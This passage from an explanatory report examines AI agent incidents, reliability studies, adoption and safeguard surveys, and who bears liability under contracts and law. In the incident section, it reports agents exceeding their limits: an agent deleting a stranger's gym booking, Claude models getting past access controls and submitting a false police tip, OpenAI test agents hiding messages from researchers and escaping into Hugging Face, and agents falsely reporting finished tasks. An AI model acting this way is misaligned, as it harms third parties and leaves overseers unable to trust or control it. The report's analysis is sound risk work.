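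In the gym-booking case of August 2026, an Australian man whom ABC News called Andrew asked an assistant to book some morning workouts. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people can install on their own computers. According to Information Age, the agent got round the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent tested a flaw in the booking software on the person in first place. That person's reservation disappeared, and Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to put the person back, but it could not.

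Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted the story, which rests largely on his account and the agent's messages. The Australian Signals Directorate responded a day after the ABC report by advising individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review the agents' actions, particularly those that could affect other people or their services. It advised companies that run online services to check for vulnerabilities and make sure users are who they claim to be.

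The first piece of advice would probably not have helped, because booking an exercise class sounds very low-risk. The harm came from a capable agent using a badly protected system. An office that approves tasks by how sensitive they sound could make the same mistake with room bookings or delivery slots.

### Tests that reached real systems

Lemkin's experiment and Andrew's gym are unlike a typical office, and companies seldom publish their own agents' mistakes. Most of the detailed evidence comes from developers' tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past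 limits on its own web-reading tool.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form on 18 July. The model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. The police marked the tip as spam, but they objected strongly to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia* reports that the police also want AI companies to take "all appropriate steps necessary" to restrict their models.

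Anthropic calls the real-world impact of these cases minimal. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic investigated itself and did not disclose how many incidents there were or in what share of runs they occurred. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often such incidents occur.

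The cases are still informative for offices because of the work Claude was doing. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean-language summary on a developers' forum, notes that the detailed examples arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. In September Anthropic had judged the misbehaviour in some earlier cybersecurity tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases were much milder, but Claude pushed past obstacles in the same way during tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

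Cybersecurity tests have produced the more serious incidents. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That rate is not a good estimate for an invoice agent, which has a different task and usually has its safeguards on.

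The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agents spent weeks exploiting OpenAI's test infrastructure. They found a way to leave messages for later agents and used it to share credentials and methods. OpenAI's researchers unknowingly wiped the messages while dealing with a server outage. Within two days the agents found another channel, and they eventually escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

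Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, called this a "watershed moment" and expects attackers to start using groups of agents in the same way on purpose. OpenAI slowed some of its research to improve its safeguards, and California later sued the company.

Hardly any office will set groups of agents to work on hacking problems, but OpenAI missed a channel between its own agents despite having far more expertise than the wholesaler. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar weakness on a smaller scale. The company searched its recent tests and found several mistakes in how staff had set up sandboxes. Its models had used these mistakes, though without compromising any outside system. An adopter's own setup will probably contain mistakes too, and a persistent agent is quite likely to find them.

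### What a rate of cheating would mean for an office

Incidents cannot establish how common the behaviour is. In an office, that depends on how often an agent has the chance to take a shortcut and how often it then takes one. Most invoices, for example, match their purchase orders, so an agent processing them has no reason to cheat.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the assistant's 10,000 payments a year offer a shortcut. A model that takes one shortcut in 100 would take about one a year, and a model that takes half would take about 50. Some would do no damage, and others would resemble the split £8,000 payment. A vendor could compare models by testing them on tasks where cheating is possible and gives an advantage, but only a study of the wholesaler's own work could show how many of its payments offer a shortcut.

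### Inconsistent agents

An agent that never cheats can still be unreliable. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to NIST, draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers carried out more than 500 benchmark runs and repeated each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded requests, changed data formats and introduced technical faults, and compared each agent's stated confidence with its results.

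Agents often got different results when they repeated the same task. They tended to cope well with real faults, such as a service that timed out, but a harmless change of wording could make them fail. Most were also poor at telling which tasks they would get wrong. On open-ended tasks, this ability had not improved in 18 months of model development, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the agent to ask for help when it is unsure.

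An agent's consistency matters as well as its accuracy. Imagine two AI accounts agents that each process 90% of invoices correctly. One always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, which make up a tenth of the total, so the wholesaler can send those to the clerk. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice. If the wholesaler tests it five times on the same invoice, it will pass every time in 59% of cases (0.9⁵), but it will still have a 10% chance of failing on the sixth attempt.

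The Princeton University researchers distinguish between agents whose work a person reviews before it takes effect and agents that act alone. They think agents acting alone in critical infrastructure and similar settings would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and that no agent was close to that. For the wholesaler, 99.9% reliability would mean ten wrong payments a year. That might be tolerable if the payments were small and recoverable, so an office does not necessarily need agents as reliable as critical infrastructure does.

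The study tested models released between early 2024 and late 2025, and the strongest models now are much more capable. However, over that period overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily, and larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways to approach a task. It would be rash to assume, without repeating the tests, that the newest models have solved the problem. The researchers also say that errors and ambiguous tasks in the benchmarks distorted some of their measurements, and benchmark tasks are usually tidier than real work such as handling a shared mailbox.

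### Two weeks with email, chat and no restrictions

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to those of a real, messy office. The OpenClaw agents had their own email accounts, file storage and memory, and shared chat groups with their owners, other people and sometimes other agents. Four of the six agents listed in the paper used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers made ordinary requests and tried to break the agents.

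The paper describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, wasted computing resources in loops and passed unsafe practices to one another. In a dispute about keeping information confidential, one agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

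Those false reports are probably the most important finding for the wholesaler. The clerk sees a short summary at the end of each run and has little time to compare it with the payment log. If the summary can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it, the wholesaler needs a record from the payment system rather than from the agent.

The study cannot show how often such failures happen in offices. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, and a single example is enough to establish one. Many of the cases involved someone deliberately misleading an agent. The researchers also placed no restrictions on tools and let the agents edit their own operating instructions, which a careful employer would not do. The paper describes five further cases in which attempts to cause trouble failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge emails.

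The agents were also less independent than the title suggests. They rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them pursue a goal unprompted, and often asked for detailed instructions instead. Faulty software may explain some of this, but even after the researchers fixed the setup, the agents did not work that way without explicit instructions. Shapira and colleagues place them at a level of autonomy where an agent can carry out a defined task but cannot reliably recognise when to hand it to a person. That description fits both the Princeton finding about self-knowledge and the subscription renewal.

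### Who is responsible when nobody attacked

When there is no attacker to blame, the argument is about what the developer, the adopter and an employee each contributed to the harm. The developer controls the training that produced the agent's tendency to overstep. The adopter gave the agent the permission it used, and an employee made the request that started the task.

The case against developers is fairly strong, because they seem able to improve the behaviour they train for. The Princeton researchers found that confidence estimates and compliance with safety constraints had improved while consistency had not, and they suspect that developers had trained for the first two but not for consistency. But training cannot teach a model who at the wholesaler may sign a contract. This is why OpenAI wants permission to cover only the task, with separate approval for a new commitment, and why it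 holds the deployer responsible for the outcome. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Hugging Face break-in, so by its own rule it alone was responsible.

Blaming the employee is harder to justify. Anthropic thinks task descriptions that clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access might have prevented some of its October cases. It also accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*. Clerks would need more time to list everything an assistant must not do while clearing a backlog than to clear it themselves.

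The two cases from ordinary use divide differently:

| | Replit database | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tendency | The agent Replit built and the model it chose | Reportedly one of Anthropic's Claude models |
| Source of the permission | Replit's product, which let the agent change live data | Andrew's account, and booking software that failed to refuse |
| The request | Build an application, and change nothing during the freeze | Book classes, then a question about the waiting list |
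| Who suffered | Lemkin, the customer | A stranger |

Replit bears most of the responsibility for the deleted database. Lemkin's instruction was very clear, but it was only text in a prompt, and he had no switch to enforce it. Replit could build that switch and separate live data from development data once, for all its customers. An experienced engineer would have kept an independent copy of the database and not let a new tool near the original. It is fair to criticize a software company with its own engineers for not taking this precaution, but Replit also sells to people who cannot program and may never have heard of it.

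The gym case is less clear. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that any harness could have done the same and that the latest models from leading developers usually refuse such requests. Niusha Shafiabady, a computing professor at Australian Catholic University, blamed OpenClaw for giving models powerful tools without strong guardrails, but considered the fragile booking system the real risk. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio blamed the user's goal, the agent's autonomy and the broken authorisation, and wanted safeguards against all three.

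The booking company could most easily have saved the stranger's place. Its software needed to check that the person cancelling a reservation was the person who had made it, which would also have stopped a dishonest human customer. Andrew had more reason to expect trouble from the second request than from the first, since moving up a waiting list usually means moving past someone. Even so, he asked whether the agent could do it, and a harness that paused before changing anything would have given him the chance to say no.

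An employer in Andrew's position would find it harder to claim ignorance. If the wholesaler's assistant cancelled another company's delivery slot to get the wholesaler's cartons in sooner, the haulier's software might be at fault for allowing it. But the other company would still miss its delivery, and it would probably call the wholesaler first.

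## Whether safeguards have kept up with deployment

Replit's agent could not have deleted a live database if it had lacked permission to change it, and the wholesaler's assistant could not have renewed a subscription if the renewal had required a clerk's approval. Surveys suggest that many organisations run agents without such limits. It is harder to tell whether safeguards are falling further behind deployment, because researchers have measured the spread of agents from year to year but have seldom repeated the same questions about safeguards.

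### How many organisations use agents

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in June and July 2025 for *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), and 62% said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. This includes 39% whose organisations had begun experimenting and 23% whose organisations were "scaling" agents, meaning extending their use in at least one business function. In any given function, no more than 10% reported scaling agents.

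Capgemini's *Rise of agentic AI*, which draws on a 2025 survey of 1,500 senior executives in 14 countries, gives a much lower figure for the most advanced stage, with only 2% of organisations having deployed agents at scale. Another 12% had deployed them partially, 23% had launched pilots and 61% were exploring the idea. The 62% and the 2% describe different stages of adoption, so quoting only one of them can make agents seem either ubiquitous or rare.

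McKinsey repeated its survey in May and June 2026, with 1,719 respondents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, separate organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion from smaller ones:

| Use of agents | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least experimenting | 70% | 73% | 58% | 59% |
| Scaling in at least one function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |

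The share of organisations trying agents barely changed in a year. Use grew because large organisations moved from trials to wider deployment. Even in 2026, no more than 12% of all survey respondents were scaling agents in any one function. Scaling was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so an agent that pays invoices is probably still unusual.

Blake (2026) reports in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* that the accounting firm KPMG found 62% of large enterprises deploying agents. This newer figure is easy to confuse with McKinsey's first one, but deploying agents goes further than experimenting with them. The two surveys are compatible, because KPMG's figure falls between the 40% of large organisations that Tinkoff and colleagues found scaling agents and the 73% they found at least experimenting.

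Official figures are far lower, partly because they include many small firms. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, draws on 3,500 telephone interviews with businesses between February and May 2025. It found that 16% used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. In retail and distribution, the wholesaler's sector, 86% neither used AI nor planned to. AI use has grown since then. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, but its categories do not separate agents from other uses.

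Estimates of AI use can depend more on a survey's method than on its date. An analysis published by the Federal Reserve (2026) cites a comparison of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. Part of the spread comes from how researchers count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, but weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. TechInformed reports that the unweighted share was just over 21% by the second quarter of 2026.

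Surveys of AI use also differ in who answers them. Davis et al., economists who study AI use through surveys of firms, contrast McKinsey's estimate that 88% of businesses use AI with a Census estimate of about 9% for 2024. They doubt that everyone who answers a paid internet survey for executives is one. The Census respondents are typically not executives, so they may not know what the rest of the firm uses. Employees can also adopt tools without telling anyone. The ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses reporting any use.

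A large minority of big companies therefore probably use agents regularly, while few businesses of the wholesaler's size do. The rise from 27% to 40% among the large organisations McKinsey surveyed is the best evidence of a trend, because McKinsey asked the same question both times.

### What adopters have in place

Most surveys of agent safeguards come from companies that sell such safeguards. These companies benefit from alarming results, and they can choose the questions and the headline. Respondents, however, have an incentive to understate problems, because few managers like to admit that they have lost track of their own systems.

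An organisation cannot restrict or stop an agent it does not know about, so an inventory is the most basic safeguard. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by Strata, 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, 32% kept records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build an inventory within a year, and 8% had none. *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report*, by the security vendor Akto, also found 21%, but for fully maintained inventories that included MCP connections. In *Global CISO Insights 2026*, by Okta, which sells login systems, 47% of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all their agents. This figure may be higher because it is easier to feel confident than to keep a complete list.

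Separate identities for agents are also uncommon. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. The figures come from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, and the paper does not give the survey question or the number of respondents. It also describes all organisations outside the 21.9% as using shared keys or borrowed staff credentials, which is correct only if each respondent could choose a single answer.

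In a June 2026 VentureBeat survey that allowed multiple answers, 32% gave every agent its own limited identity, 48% did so for some agents, and 32% mostly relied on shared keys or borrowed credentials, according to Startup Kit Arabic's *The agent security gap*. Only 107 people responded, so even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 32% would be about nine points either way, and the difference from Gravitee's 21.9% may mean very little. In the Strata-sponsored survey, 44% used or planned to use permanent keys for agents, and 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Because those figures include plans, they don't measure how many organisations do this today.

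Gravitee (2026) surveyed 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents and reported that 47% of agents at large American and British firms were not actively monitored or secured. This is useful as a rough estimate by people who should know their own systems. In its press release, Gravitee also claimed that more than 1.5 million of 3 million agents were "at risk of going rogue", but this is marketing. The survey's 47% would be about 1.4 million agents, and an unmonitored agent that sorts meeting notes poses little danger.

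Managers' confidence is weak evidence that their AI agents are secure. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports a survey in which 94% of respondents expressed confidence, although only 33% of agents had least-privilege access. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, suspects that managers are confident because they have a policy and a sign-off procedure, even though they lack technical controls to enforce them once an agent is running.

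The same caution applies to official figures on AI policies, although the government has no commercial interest in selling security products. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those using AI, 17% had no policy for it, and formal written policies were most common among large businesses, at 56%. A written policy could forbid the wholesaler's clerk from letting the assistant pay a new account, but it would not block the payment.

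Human checking looks much more common. In DSIT's survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking, 67% reported a significant amount, and 2% reported none. However, few of these businesses used agents, so most of this checking probably meant reading drafts rather than approving an agent's actions.

There is less evidence on whether adopters test agents before launch or can stop them quickly. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, sponsored by the agent-security company Zenity, found that organisations often took hours or days to detect and respond to incidents. If the accounts assistant normally makes 40 payments a day, each capped at £5,000, a one-day delay could cost the wholesaler up to £200,000 even at that pace.

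Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security's State of AI and API security report* (2026) notes that most of the research its analysts see finds a gap between deployment and security. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sponsors sell similar products and may recruit similar respondents. Still, respondents who admit to sharing keys or keeping no inventory are probably telling the truth. The surveys can support the conclusion that weak controls are common, but not an exact figure such as 21.9% of organisations.

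Direct measurement would avoid some of these problems because it does not rely on people remembering or guessing the answer. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) uses data that the security company Orca collected from the cloud systems of more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Among organisations deploying AI software packages, 81% had a known vulnerability. Orca could repeat the count every quarter. However, the organisations all used Orca's platform, so they may not be typical. The figure also covers AI software in general, not just agents, and does not establish whether an attacker could have exploited the flaws.

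### What vendors disclose about testing

The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue compiled by academic researchers, is better evidence about vendors because it uses published documents instead of opinions. For the 2025 edition, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself.

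Developers publish much more about what their products can do than about their safety. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a paper accompanying a catalogue of AI agents, reports that 135 of the 240 safety-related entries had no public information, while fewer than one in ten of the other entries were blank. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% had responded by publication, and the developers of only four agents made substantive comments.

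Leon Staufer, the lead author, thinks many developers focus on the language model and disclose little about the agent built on it. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, he points out that important behaviour comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. The wholesaler could learn from a model developer's report how often planted instructions misled the model in tests, but not whether the assistant's reply tool can attach other suppliers' invoices.

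Vendors may have run tests they did not publish. A vendor might share results privately with a bank that is about to sign a large contract, and it has some reason to withhold details that would help attackers. Developers have also released new models and more test results since the researchers compiled this edition. But the wholesaler cannot compare products using results it cannot see, so private testing does little for small customers unless an outsider can confirm that it happened and what it covered.

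The tests also need to match how the agent will work. In the catalogue, which rates autonomy from level 1 to level 5, business agents typically operate at levels 1 to 2 during design and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. An assistant that behaves well while its designer watches each step may behave differently when it works through 40 invoices alone.

### What incident figures can show

If safeguards were adequate, incidents would be rare or minor. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), the announcement of the Zenity-sponsored survey, suggests that they are common. So does a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group behind a security standard for agents, which Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* summarises. The questions varied a great deal:

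| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Agents had exceeded their intended permissions | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| AIUC-1 briefing | Risky agent behaviour, such as unauthorised access or exposing data | 80% |
| Gravitee | An agent-related security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected, in the past year | 88% |

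Gravitee's 88% figure counts a suspicion that came to nothing the same as a stolen customer database. "Risky behaviour" can include an agent opening the wrong folder and doing nothing with the contents. The publicised flaws can also make the damage look worse than it was, because researchers found GitLost and ReLeak and nobody has identified a victim of either.

Other harm goes unrecorded. Anthropic took two months to detect and report its model's false police tip, and few offices study their agents as closely as Anthropic does. Shapira and colleagues found that agents can give false reports, so an office that relies on its agent's summaries might never learn of a failure. A company that finds out usually has little to gain by announcing it. Nobody knows whether the missed cases outweigh the exaggerated ones.

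The share of companies with an incident also rises as companies add agents, even if the agents are no less safe. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. About 10% of companies with ten agents would have at least one incident, as would about 45% of companies with 60 agents (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). The Cloud Security Alliance's 47% could therefore come from many fairly safe agents or from a few dangerous ones. Calculating a useful incident rate would require the number of agents, the number of tasks and the size of each loss.

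Figures on losses are scarce and broad. The AIUC-1 briefing cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 64% of companies with turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. The figure covers all kinds of AI, not just agents, and $1 million is less than 0.1% of annual turnover for companies of this size.

Incident data also cannot yet show which safeguards work in practice. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large, long-term study has compared incident rates between organisations that adopt specific technical controls and those that rely on broader governance. The case for limits such as short-lived credentials therefore depends on how they work, controlled tests and experience with other software.

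### Whether the gap is growing

Whether safeguards have kept up with deployment can depend on whether the measure is the share of agents protected or the number left unprotected. Suppose a company has 100 agents, and half have their own identities and logs. A year later it has 200 agents, and 60% have these protections. The protected share has risen from 50% to 60%, but the number of unprotected agents has also risen, from 50 to 80.

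Counting unprotected agents leaves out what the agents can do. Eighty unprotected agents that summarise meetings may matter less than one that can make payments. A better test is whether each agent has controls that suit its access on the day it receives that access. To apply this test, researchers would have to sample individual agents, record their permissions and protections, and repeat the survey every year.

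The available evidence falls well short of showing whether safeguards have kept up with deployment. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* offers something close to a trend. A year earlier, 91% of organisations in Okta's survey were using agents, but only 10% had a well-developed strategy for managing the identities of software rather than people. In 2026, 53% of executives reported a strategy for managing AI. This is encouraging, but a strategy for AI is much broader than a strategy for software identities, so the change of question may explain much of the increase. In the Strata-sponsored survey, 40% of organisations were increasing their identity and security budgets to accommodate agents, which also suggests some progress.

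Many adopters appear to lack basic protections while large companies are using agents more widely. It is plausible but unproven that protection is getting worse relative to deployment.

Safeguards could also catch up if worried companies deployed agents more slowly. Riggs and colleagues report that respondents to NIST's call for evidence widely agreed that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. In Okta's *Survey* of 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026, 69% said such concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. People who work in security or respond to a call for evidence about it are more likely than most to think it important. Okta also addressed its results to software companies that might build products like Okta's into their own.

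Most businesses in DSIT's research said that their concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. In the ONS figures for June 2026, 41% of businesses with ten or more employees reported no barriers to using AI, and those that reported barriers mostly mentioned cost or a lack of expertise. These answers concern AI as a whole, but DSIT found businesses more likely to face significant barriers with agents (32%) than with text generation (18%). Capgemini found that trust in fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year.

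Security worries probably delay some projects, particularly those that would give an agent sensitive access. Large organisations have still expanded their use of agents, and nobody can observe how fast they would have done so without these worries. Some projects will also fail for several reasons at once. Blake cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, because of unclear value as well as poor governance.

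Caution does not seem to prevent companies from benefiting from AI. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6% of respondents who reported the largest gains from AI were much more likely than others to be working on the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions, so they may have been working on this risk because they had more agents.

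## Who bears the loss when an agent causes harm

Companies have more reason to invest in safeguards if they pay when an agent causes harm. Contracts decide in advance who bears many of these losses. The law can override a contract or apply where there isn't one, and insurance can spread the cost. Under current contracts, law and insurance, the wholesaler would probably have to absorb the £2,340 that its accounts assistant paid to an attacker.

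### What vendors accept in their contracts

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, cover agents explicitly. Customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and they are responsible for what it does and shares on their behalf, including its purchases and payments. They must also supervise the agent in proportion to the possible consequences, monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with their bank. The terms contain no exception for an agent that an attacker has misled. A lawyer could argue that an agent paying a thief is not acting on the customer's behalf, but that argument may not succeed.

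Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no clause on agents but lead to much the same result. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a person should review the model's output before anyone uses it.

The table compares these terms with the May 2025 version of the services agreement that OpenAI offers to businesses.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
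|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will largely match its documentation | None; the customer takes it "as is" |
| Most the company will usually pay | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Usually excluded | Excluded |
| Legal claims it will cover for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |

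The last row concerns indemnities, which are promises to pay if someone else sues the customer. If an artist sued the wholesaler because a model had copied a drawing, the indemnity might cover the claim. Neither company's standard indemnity covers losses from prompt injection, such as a payment diverted by a planted instruction, because nobody's intellectual property is involved.

OpenAI's promise about documentation is more useful. If the documentation said that a sandbox blocked connections to unlisted sites, and the sandbox let one through, the customer could claim that OpenAI had broken its promise. The customer would have a weaker claim if a model followed a planted instruction, because OpenAI publishes how often its models do so. OpenAI's limit on its liability also does not apply to gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Anthropic lists no such exception, although its limit applies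 only as far as the law allows.

Customers have less protection when a product is still in testing, as the newest agents can be. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability for losses from a test product to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud caps its liability for pre-release products at $25,000 and offers no indemnity for them. A company that connects a preview version of an agent to its payment system has therefore given up most of its claims against the vendor.

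The wholesaler has no contract with a model developer. It bought the assistant from a software vendor, which accepted the developer's terms and has a strong incentive to offer its own customers similar ones. Suppose the vendor pays the developer £100,000 a year, and the vendor's customers lose £1.17 million to a single reusable attack. Even if the vendor proved that the developer had broken the contract, it could usually recover no more than £100,000. A vendor that had promised to compensate its customers in full would have to pay the rest itself.

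Liability can also pass from the model provider to the vendor. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models agrees to cover claims that others bring against OpenAI over that product. If the wholesaler sued OpenAI and won, the small vendor might have to pay. These are standard terms, and a large bank can often negotiate better ones, but a wholesaler buying a subscription online probably cannot.

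Model developers are not certain that their contracts will protect them. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that customers and users could bring claims over agents' actions under an uncertain legal framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company was unsure who would be responsible for an agent's actions and how well its contracts would hold up. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omitted ones. Still, the warning is notable because Anthropic's terms already put so much of the responsibility on the customer.

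### Who answers for an agent in court

In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay damages. Courts have generally treated automated systems as tools through which a company acts.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, because a company is responsible for everything on its website. Decisions of this small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts, but any adopter would find it hard to avoid the same reasoning. California has gone further with a statute that, since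 January 2026, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The wholesaler would have similar trouble getting out of the £1,200 subscription. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two companies' programs had traded with each other, with no human involvement, at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that they were binding contracts. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. The signing service received a valid order from an existing customer and had no reason to suspect a mistake, so the wholesaler would probably have to pay.

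An agent makes the *Quoine* approach harder to apply, because nobody at the wholesaler or the vendor wrote a rule about renewing subscriptions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that the technical standards for connecting agents can establish that an agent had permission to log in, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it to make the deal. They propose a public registry that ties each agent to a responsible person or company. This would make a defendant easier to identify, but it would not solve the wholesaler's problem, because everyone already knows whose assistant it was.

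Vendors can be liable for work they do on a customer's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use to sort job applications, discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since they had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. The court has not found that Workday discriminated. Its ruling makes it harder for a vendor to argue that it only supplies a tool when its product makes decisions about people. But the reasoning rests on anti-discrimination laws that cover an employer's agents, so it does not make every AI vendor liable for its customers' losses.

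### Carelessness and purely financial losses

Where no contract applies, the usual claim is negligence. The injured person has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the damage.

Adopters will find it increasingly hard to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. Blycha and colleagues note that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, rather than exactly how it happened. They argue that deployers ought to know about this kind of harm now that incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been publicised. A court would then weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the risk, and an employer that gave an agent unlimited payment powers to save a few minutes of setup would look careless.

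Official guidance can also affect what counts as reasonable. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's client note on the May guidance, advises companies to check their agents against two published lists of known threats before launch. The firm thinks this may help create a "defensible record" that the companies considered the risks. Such a record is worth having, but it could also count against a company that identified a danger and launched anyway.

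The wholesaler would face a different obstacle if it sued the model developer, because English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen digging up a road cut the power to a factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on four more batches it could have melted while the power was off. The £2,340 loss is also purely financial, and the developer never dealt with the wholesaler or promised it anything. American courts apply a similar rule with many exceptions.

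Claims for physical harm are easier to bring to court than claims for financial loss. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed, though earlier courts had often doubted that software was a product. That ruling is much more useful to someone injured by a software-controlled machine than to a wholesaler that loses money to a fraudster.

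Public authorities can also sue. California filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading public statements about safety. The case concerns a developer's own testing rather than a customer's agent. But if California won, developers would have an incentive to spend more on safety, and customer contracts could not remove that incentive.

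### Three European laws

The wholesaler is British, so EU law would matter to it mainly through vendors that also sell in the EU. These vendors will probably not build a less secure version for Britain. Only one of the three main EU laws gives victims a right to compensation.

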